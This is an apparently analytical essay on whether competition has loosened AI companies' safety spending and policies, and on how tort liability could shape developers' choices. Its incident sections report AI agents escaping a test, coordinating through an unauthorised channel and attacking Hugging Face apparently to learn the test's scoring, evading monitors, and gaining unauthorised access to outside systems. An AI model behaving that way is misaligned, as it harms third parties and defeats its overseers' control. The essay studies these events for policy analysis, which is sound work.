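Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also published their training code and trained versions of the tool for popular open models. Anthropic paid for the research, and its competitors can use it. Economists call this kind of benefit to others a spillover.

Some safety research pays off for the company that does it, even though others benefit from it too. Developers have spent years refining methods that train a model on people's judgments of its answers, and these methods also make the model a better product. Trout is more worried about exploratory work, such as the search for AI systems that researchers could mathematically prove safe. Most of the cost of this work comes at the start, and the company pays it in full however many customers it has.

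Suppose a safety project costs $30 million and would save the industry $40 million in lost business and damages. A company that served the whole market would pay for it. If four equal companies share the market, each saves only $10 million, so none will pay for the project alone. A company might still pay if it could keep the finding secret and use it to win customers from its rivals. If rivals can copy the finding, that gain disappears and each company does better to wait for another to pay. When the project protects only third parties, companies may save almost nothing unless courts make them pay for the harm.

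Amodei sees copying as an advantage because a safety method that Anthropic publishes can make other companies' models safer too. He also describes a reward that comes from recruits rather than customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

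This could give companies a reason to fund work that customers never notice. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and taking an interest in a practice is easier than adopting it. Recruits can respond only to practices they know about, so the mechanism favours published research over a thorough internal test that nobody outside hears of. Amodei also acknowledges that Anthropic has the most influence when it leads the field, but that its lead speeds the field up.

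Larger training runs compete with exploratory research for an AI company's money. Trout notes that more data and computing power reliably improve models across many subjects, whereas an exploratory project may produce nothing. The company can also sell access to the improved model without publishing its training methods.

In The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), ten current and former OpenAI employees said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT as Google and Anthropic caught up. Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing power, and people close to the company said those working on other kinds of models often got none, or too little to test their ideas. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected this account and said long-term, foundational research still received most of the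 company's computing power and investment. Both accounts could be true if Chen and the employees mean different things by long-term research. Neither account shows what happened to safety research in particular.

### What the spending figures leave out

A direct test of the argument would compare the share of resources that developers spend on safety with the share they would spend without rivals. The available figures are far from sufficient for that comparison.

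In September 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no number. Two months later the company moved more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dozens of technical staff had already moved, mainly from teams that train and run models. We can't calculate a share from these numbers without knowing how many people worked on safety before and how many work on everything else. The projects also include computing clusters that make it harder for hackers to steal Anthropic's models and technology. This security protects the public from thieves who might misuse a model, but a company in a race has its own reasons to pay for it, because it also protects the company's most valuable property.

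OpenAI reports that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This is a considerable expense for something customers do not see. The figure covers only monitoring, not interpretability or work on safer training methods. It would also be higher for an inefficient monitor than for an efficient one that caught just as much.

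*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and shifted resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The risk of harm to third parties had been easy to ignore, but the harm became expensive once it happened in public. Anthropic, by contrast, announced that it would postpone training its next model and transfer staff, and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

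Figures for whole research fields have other gaps. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering AI models. That is small next to an industry that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on research and development, but a headcount doesn't measure computing power or the quality of the work. Counting published papers instead would miss the tests and monitoring systems that companies keep private.

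### Are larger models harder to make safe?

Competition could also weaken robustness and interpretability indirectly, if the larger models it produces are harder to make reliable or to understand.

The guessing rates do not suggest that unreliability simply grows with capability. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's general index in October with a guessing rate of 11 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in November with 59 percent. Training choices seem to matter a great deal. Carbon guesses more often than its weaker predecessor, Argon, but one pair of models cannot establish a trend. These rankings also measure capability rather than size, and guessing is only one aspect of robustness.

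Automation can help developers find weaknesses. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of using automation to match the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, nearly three months early. The company compared an automated system's attacks with the outsiders' attacks on its safeguards against biological weapons. Developers must still fix the weaknesses they find, and attackers can automate their search too.

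The most encouraging evidence on interpretability comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire. He trained versions of an image-recognition model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that he could broadly understand all of them. One neuron in a small version might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars. His preliminary study of a language model, Qwen3-32B, suggested that roughly 90 percent of neuron responses had one main function, and he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

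In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the two percentages measure different things. He considers the work important but does not think it means researchers will soon solve interpretability. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also different from knowing why millions of them together led a model to attack a website.

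Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore increasingly need tools that inspect a model's internal activity. Capable models can help build and run those tools, but this takes computing power that the developer could otherwise use to train its next model.

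## Have AI companies loosened their safety practices under competitive pressure?

Anyone can compare successive versions of a developer's published rules for signs that it has become less careful over time, which spending figures can't show. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, according to Anthropic (2026).

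OpenAI and Anthropic have since relaxed several of their rules. These are the main changes, with the reasons the companies gave:

| Date and company | Before | After | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Repeat full tests for dangerous capabilities after three months of improvements to a model | Repeat them after six months | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
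| March 2025, Anthropic | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one | Reconsider all danger thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| April 2025, OpenAI | Track persuasion as a severe risk under the framework | Deal with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse | Persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm |
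| April 2025, OpenAI | No exception for what rivals do | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | The rival's model would raise the risk whatever OpenAI did |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Guard against theft by insiders, except highly sophisticated ones under a state's control | Exclude all sophisticated insiders and all those under a state's control | So few employees could steal a model that they barely affect the risk |
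| February 2026, Anthropic | Pause training if the required security is not ready | Promise delays only in situations that depend on rivals | A company that paused alone could leave the world less safe |

OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned rivals in their reasons for two of these changes, OpenAI's new exception and Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause. Competition may have contributed to the others too. Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders the same month it first put that level of security into force, when a wider rule would have been harder to meet. But its technical explanation is plausible, and the policy doesn't link the change to a competitor.

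### OpenAI's exception for rivals

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the model's risk "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model with dangerous capabilities to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

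The new exception lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the exception as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

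The reasoning concerns marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what already exists. If a rival's model will help anyone plan a cyberattack, a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead, so OpenAI's safeguard prevents less harm but is as burdensome to the company as before.

OpenAI included the requirement that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's to avoid a "race to the bottom". This requirement achieves little if the rival has almost no safeguards, because nearly anything would be more protective. The condition on overall risk is stricter, but if several developers used the same test, each might accept its own small increase in risk even if the combined increase was large. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this exception and of the change on persuasion.

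Anthropic's promise to pause was never unconditional, because a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) already contained a similar exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because doing so would add little risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

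### Anthropic's promise to pause

The body of that 2025 policy was much firmer than the footnote. If a model in training became capable enough to need stronger security, Anthropic would "pause training" until that security was in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces the promise to pause back to the first version of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. An appendix sets out three situations in which rivals' conduct affects its own:

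- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clearly no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

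A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The promise for a company in the lead resembles how the leading team behaves in Armstrong's model, where that team is only as careful as its lead allows. The promise to match careful competitors is closer to the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh study. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation that most worries people who call for a legal backstop. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix.

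Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports.

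Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had turned towards economic growth and competitiveness. Later safety levels might also require some security measures that no single company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND described its strictest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

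Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, identified another problem with it, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold, it could be forced to slow down while its competitors kept building. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the model had not crossed it, though Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise that binds one company can make its safety tests less trustworthy, which weakens the case for relying on such promises.

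The new policy also added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and grade itself publicly on a list of safety goals. Although Anthropic gave up a promise about future models, it kept the safeguards on current ones and said it would maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons.

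### Shorter tests, late reports and disputed compliance

A company can also relax its practices without changing its rules. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In its framework, OpenAI gives a partly technical reason for changing how it tests, which is that models now improve without a long new training run, so it releases them more often and needs automated tests that keep up. A shorter review may find as much as a longer one if more of it is automated, so the length of a review is a poor measure of its quality. But competition is an obvious reason to release each improvement quickly.

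The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has documented several disputes over compliance. Gallagher describes three of them.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards in case such a model acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI conceded that its measures might not appear to meet this standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models able to work independently for long periods. The framework's description of the danger mentions that ability, which gives this reading some support. However, its list of required safeguards does not mention the ability and applies to any large-scale internal use of a model with a High cyber rating.

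Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 in the same month. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but at first it said that its tests of the older model applied to the update. It later said it had run additional tests and the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety document. Gallagher infers that users had been using an unannounced new model during that week.

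Elon Musk's company xAI published its full framework six months after its own deadline. The framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models.

Gallagher concludes that safety commitments give way when they conflict with a release. All three cases fit that conclusion, but none of the companies mentioned rivals in its explanation. A company with no competitors might have interpreted its own rules just as loosely to earn revenue sooner.

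*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored compliance more systematically. It covered 16 companies that had made eight promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including outside testing and protection against theft. The researchers scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions, using what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting model parameters from theft, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

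A zero meant the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The companies had never agreed to publish evidence for most of the promises, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The scores therefore measure disclosure as well as conduct. They also come from a single date, so they can't show whether practices loosened.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the six highest scores, so the results do not suggest that competition at the frontier leads to the worst compliance. But these companies were also among the first to sign, and some low scorers do not develop large models, so several of the promises fit them poorly.

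### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings on August 26 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

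The barriers OpenAI had relied on failed, and its monitoring did not stop hundreds of agents from coordinating. A later METR report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), examined the monitoring system as it stood on July 21. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested it for three weeks and found several ways for an agent to evade it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

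Monitoring takes computing power, so OpenAI had a competitive reason to do without it, though this doesn't establish that competition was why it did. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. California has since sued over the incident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

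Anthropic and Meta had the same problem as OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident. Competition may have led several companies to skimp on the same precautions, or they may all have underestimated a new technical problem.

To find out whether competition has loosened safety practices, investigators would need far more access than they usually get. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to be able to rerun the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. Interviews would matter most for judging the role of competition, because only staff can say whether someone proposed better monitoring and why managers turned it down.

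### Outside reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has opened its risk reports to outside criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on AI that automates research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed. Anthropic said in its February announcement that the new policy did not yet require such reviews for its models and that it was piloting the reviews.

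METR's next review was harsher. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

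Anthropic's August report also disclosed lapses. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. These disclosures don't show whether Anthropic has become less careful, because it published much less about its internal practices before. A company that investigates itself and invites reviewers will look worse than an equally careless company that does neither.

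Under the 2026 policy, reviewers publish their opinions and Anthropic decides what to do, so METR's criticism does not oblige the company to delay anything. If models become more capable and the safeguards remain as METR described them, METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low will no longer hold.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has also slowed down. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

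In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough. Each model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

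OpenAI made these costly changes without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But both pauses were short and came after the Hugging Face break-in, when the company was under intense public scrutiny. The September pause did not stop its commercial plans. According to Basu, OpenAI presented a new personal assistant and other products on September 29, while the most advanced training was still halted. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

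### The White House accord

On the same day, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which Business Standard sets out:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack other systems.
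2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves open the possibility of later laws, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

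Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance, suit each company's line of business, and let the public verify what companies do. The accord is more specific than the 2023 promises about who should check whom, but it doesn't name an auditor or a testing method, and it leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves. Its terms are also the same for Nvidia as for companies whose main business is frontier models. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race.

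### Was competition the cause?

OpenAI's exception and Anthropic's retreat are the clearest cases because both companies' rules explicitly mention rivals. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Their comments concern the pace of development and do not explain Google's handling of Deep Think.

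A company's own statement about why it loosened a safety practice is useful evidence, but it can understate or overstate the role of competition. A company that cut a test to beat a rival may prefer to give a technical reason, and one that wanted more revenue may prefer to blame rivals.

Politics is one of at least three plausible causes of Anthropic's policy change. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* points out that the change came during a dispute with the Trump administration. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic held its position and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart, so restraint can sometimes bring customers,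 even though a rival was ready to take the government's business.

Anthropic also learned that its thresholds were hard to apply. A company without competitors would have learned the same thing, and would probably have rewritten a rule that required impossible security. But that company could have waited for the slow laboratory studies to finish before training a stronger model. Similarly, the lack of government action matters so much to Anthropic because regulation could have held back its competitors too. Competition therefore makes the other two causes more serious, and the three are hard to separate.

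Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, argues that competitive pressure weakened AI companies' voluntary commitments, but that the companies helped create that pressure. He told Axios that they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn those commitments into law.

The evidence that companies weakened their promises is stronger than the evidence that they weakened safeguards already in use. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to pause for long, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its failures became public. OpenAI's September pause shows that a leading developer can stop for 11 days without its rivals' agreement. Anthropic's old policy might have required a pause of months or years, which no frontier developer has tried.

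## How would liability change a developer's choices?

A developer can't rewrite a court's order to pay damages the way it can rewrite its own safety framework. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law will do more for AI safety than new rules would, as Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). The legal experts in Eastland's article are less confident, because few precedents establish who pays for the damage an AI agent does or how careful its developer has to be.

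### When a precaution pays

Tort law lets people who have been harmed sue those responsible. Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* summarises the case behind its best-known test of carelessness. In January 1944 a tug accidentally set a barge loose, and it drifted away and sank with a cargo of flour while the employee who should have been watching it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand, of a federal appeals court in New York, had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. He compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *PL*.

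In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell compared the incentives that the two rules create. Suppose a developer spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The total expected cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Let *r* be the level of spending that minimizes this total. At that level, one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

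Under strict liability, the developer pays for both care and harm, so it spends *r*, the amount that minimizes the expected total. Under negligence, a court treats *r* as reasonable care, and a developer that spends *r* owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. A developer that spends less bears the expected total, which is at least *r* + *p*(*r*)*h* and therefore more than *r*, so the developer does best to spend *r* under negligence too.

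Both rules therefore produce the same level of care under ideal conditions. Shavell assumes that the parties care only about average outcomes and that lawsuits cost nothing. Victims must also sue successfully, and the developer must be able to pay. Under negligence, the court has to work out *r*, but under strict liability it needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was.

### A worked example

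In an example with invented figures, a developer can spend $100 million on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $20 billion accident from 1.0 to 0.4 percent. Expected harm falls by $120 million, from $200 million to $80 million. The precaution also delays the next model, and the delay may cost the developer $200 million in business lost to rivals.

| Situation | Cost to the developer | Expected damages avoided | Takes the precaution? |
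|---|---|---|---|
| No liability, no business lost | $100 million | $0 | No |
| Strict liability, no business lost | $100 million | $120 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, business lost to rivals | $300 million | $120 million | No |
| Strict liability, every rival must take the same precaution | $100 million | $120 million | Yes |

In the third row, the developer declines a precaution that would benefit society. Most of the $200 million it would lose by taking it would go to its rivals, so the loss to the economy as a whole would be much smaller.

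Holding every rival strictly liable does not solve this. Suppose all the others take the precaution, and a developer that skips it can win $200 million of their business. Skipping it also saves the developer $100 million and adds only $120 million to its expected damages. Each developer therefore prefers to skip the precaution whatever the others do. A rule that requires all of them to take it removes the opportunity to gain business by skipping it.

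Larger damages could have the same effect without a common rule. The developer would take the precaution if it expected an accident to cost it more than $50 billion, two and a half times the actual harm. Courts could set damages at that level only if they knew roughly how much business was at stake.

Negligence can sometimes give a developer more reason to take a precaution than strict liability does. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing, so the precaution saves it the entire $200 million in expected damages, compared with $120 million under strict liability. Even $200 million is less than the precaution's $300 million cost. But if the delay cost only $80 million, bringing the total to $180 million, the developer would take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability.

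This advantage depends on two decisions by the courts. If they make a careless developer pay only for accidents that the precaution would have prevented, the expected saving from taking the precaution falls back to $120 million. If they count lost business as part of the burden in Hand's formula, *B* rises to $300 million and skipping it looks reasonable, which would make competitive pressure a legal excuse.

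### How much risky activity to undertake

Risk depends on how much people do something as well as how carefully they do it. A driver who never speeds will still, on average, injure more people if they drive twice as far. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* explains that courts ask whether a driver's speed was reasonable, but not whether the trips were worth the danger. Careful drivers therefore keep driving even when the expected harm to others exceeds their own benefit.

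In another invented example, a developer can earn $3 million by running a group of experimental AI agents for a month. Reasonable precautions cost $1 million and still leave $4 million in expected harm to outsiders. Under negligence, the developer takes the precautions, pays no damages and makes $2 million. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the harm and would expect to lose $2 million, so it does not run the agents.

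For AI, the level of activity includes how many agents a company runs, how often it releases models and whether it trains a more powerful one this year or next. These choices determine how fast the race between developers moves. A court applying negligence law can readily ask whether a developer monitored its agents, but would find it hard to decide that a carefully monitored training run should have waited until next year. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide that. The developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so it has a reason to consider the risk when choosing whether to wait.

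Strict liability can also discourage activity that benefits the public. If the findings of the experiment were worth $5 million to other companies and their customers, society would gain $3 million from running it, but the developer would still refuse. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) raises this objection to broad strict liability. The objection is a serious one for AI research because rivals copy much of it. A company that is strictly liable for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may be too cautious, particularly if it has no rivals to make it hurry.

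### What reasonable care means for a frontier model

Under US tort law, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care to avoid injuring people or damaging property. Frontier developers have this duty even towards people who never use their models. To decide what care was reasonable, courts consider earlier cases, expert opinion, statutes and industry practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that a frontier developer's duties might include testing for dangerous behaviour, installing effective safeguards and protecting the model from theft.

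One of their hypothetical cases resembles what OpenAI's agents did two years later. Researchers test a model by asking it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company may be liable for failing to contain it. In the Hugging Face case, a court could ask whether OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, watched them closely enough and responded quickly. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) reports these questions from a panel of legal and technical experts.

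Hand's formula is hard to apply to such a case. A court could roughly estimate *B* from the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring. But before July 2026 nobody had good data on how often hundreds of agents would escape a test and attack a third party, so a jury would have to estimate *P* in hindsight, relying on experts who may have professional ties to the companies.

Industry practice is easier for a court to observe, but it may be a poor standard if competition has weakened it. A developer that ignores precautions its rivals have adopted is in a weak legal position. A plaintiff has a harder case if every company skips the same precaution, but could still win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios even though the industry had not generally adopted them.

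This use of industry practice can also lead competition to improve safety. When one developer publishes a cheap and effective safeguard, a plaintiff can ask why a rival did not install it. Other companies then risk damages if they leave the safeguard out, even though it may have attracted no customers.

Negligence liability can discourage companies from looking for danger. If a developer tests a model, finds a serious risk and releases it anyway, a plaintiff can use the test results as evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that some companies will avoid such tests or keep no record of them. Lawyers who advise AI companies, however, recommend keeping records. An article on the legal site Mondaq about the bill now before the Senate urges companies to document their tests, risk assessments and rejected designs, because these records may help them defend themselves.

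A developer that expects reassuring results has good reason to test its models and keep records, while one that expects alarming results may not. Strict liability reduces the incentive to stay ignorant, because a developer owes the same damages whether or not it has records. A legislature could also require the tests.

### Is a model a product?

If a model is legally a product, victims can sue over a defective design or an inadequate warning. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found few decisions on whether software counts as a product. The most common answer was that it does only when it is part of a physical product, such as a car.

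In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida has since let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed, according to a separate Mondaq survey of AI lawsuits. The court ruled at an early stage of the case and on a mass-market app, and it did not establish that the general-purpose models behind such apps are products. AI companies often argue that what a chatbot writes is speech, so plaintiffs now focus on design choices such as safeguards and default settings.

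To show that a reasonable safer design existed for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, a plaintiff might have to retrain it differently, which no plaintiff can afford. Comparing the model with a rival's would be more practical, but the rival's model might be safer only because it is less capable.

Product liability also fits badly when the developer has not supplied the model to anyone. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A company in Hugging Face's position would have a more natural claim in negligence. This gap matters because competition may lead developers to test their most powerful models hastily before anyone outside can buy them.

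### Harm that comes through a user

A plaintiff must also show that the developer's conduct caused the injury. Someone who loses money to a thief may never learn that the thief used an AI model, let alone which one. Even if the victim finds out, the developer will argue that the thief alone is responsible because the thief chose to steal.

Courts have increasingly asked whether the developer could have foreseen a thief's misuse of its model. If it could not, the misuse usually breaks the legal link between the developer and the harm. Frontier developers have publicly warned that criminals may use their models for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they will struggle to call such misuse unforeseeable. But some US courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, partly because they considered such liability bad policy. Van der Merwe and colleagues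 expect states to differ over AI in the same way.

Suppose a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, a crime the user did not ask for and the developer did not intend. California's AB 316 limits a defendant's ability to escape responsibility by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. Keith's panel pointed out that it is even harder to say whose decision caused the damage when several people have modified an openly available model.

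Developers can also use contracts to shift costs to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider's terms that make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms do not normally bind a third party whom the model harms. They may still weaken the developer's incentives, because a customer who loses money cannot recover it from the company best placed to fix the model.

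### Is frontier development abnormally dangerous?

Courts already impose strict liability for a few activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as storing explosives in a populated area. According to Shavell (2018), the activity must be uncommon and must remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care.

Training a frontier model is uncommon, since only a handful of companies do it, but more than a billion people use AI. Whether AI meets the second condition therefore depends on which activity a court considers. The first condition is harder to settle, because a developer will argue that better containment and monitoring can make its models safe. A plaintiff who agrees has part of a negligence claim, but a weaker case for strict liability.

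In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell argues that courts should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon. Negligence doesn't limit how much of a dangerous activity people engage in, whether or not the activity is common, and there is more to limit when it is. The requirement could have an odd effect for AI, because the argument for holding companies strictly liable for autonomous agents would weaken as more companies used them.

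Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably treat AI as abnormally dangerous, but note that judges rarely add to the list of activities that qualify. Courts also seldom apply strict liability for such activities to a manufacturer after it has sold the dangerous object. The doctrine is therefore most promising for models that a developer is still training or testing, which product liability barely covers.

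### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Developers would then be strictly liable, meaning liable for the resulting harm however careful they had been. He would also allow punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's loss, even when the developer was not malicious or reckless.

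The second proposal addresses catastrophes so large that no court could collect damages, because the company could not pay and its victims might not be alive to sue. Weil wants courts to charge developers for this risk earlier, when the same kind of fault causes an accident small enough for the developer to compensate the victims.

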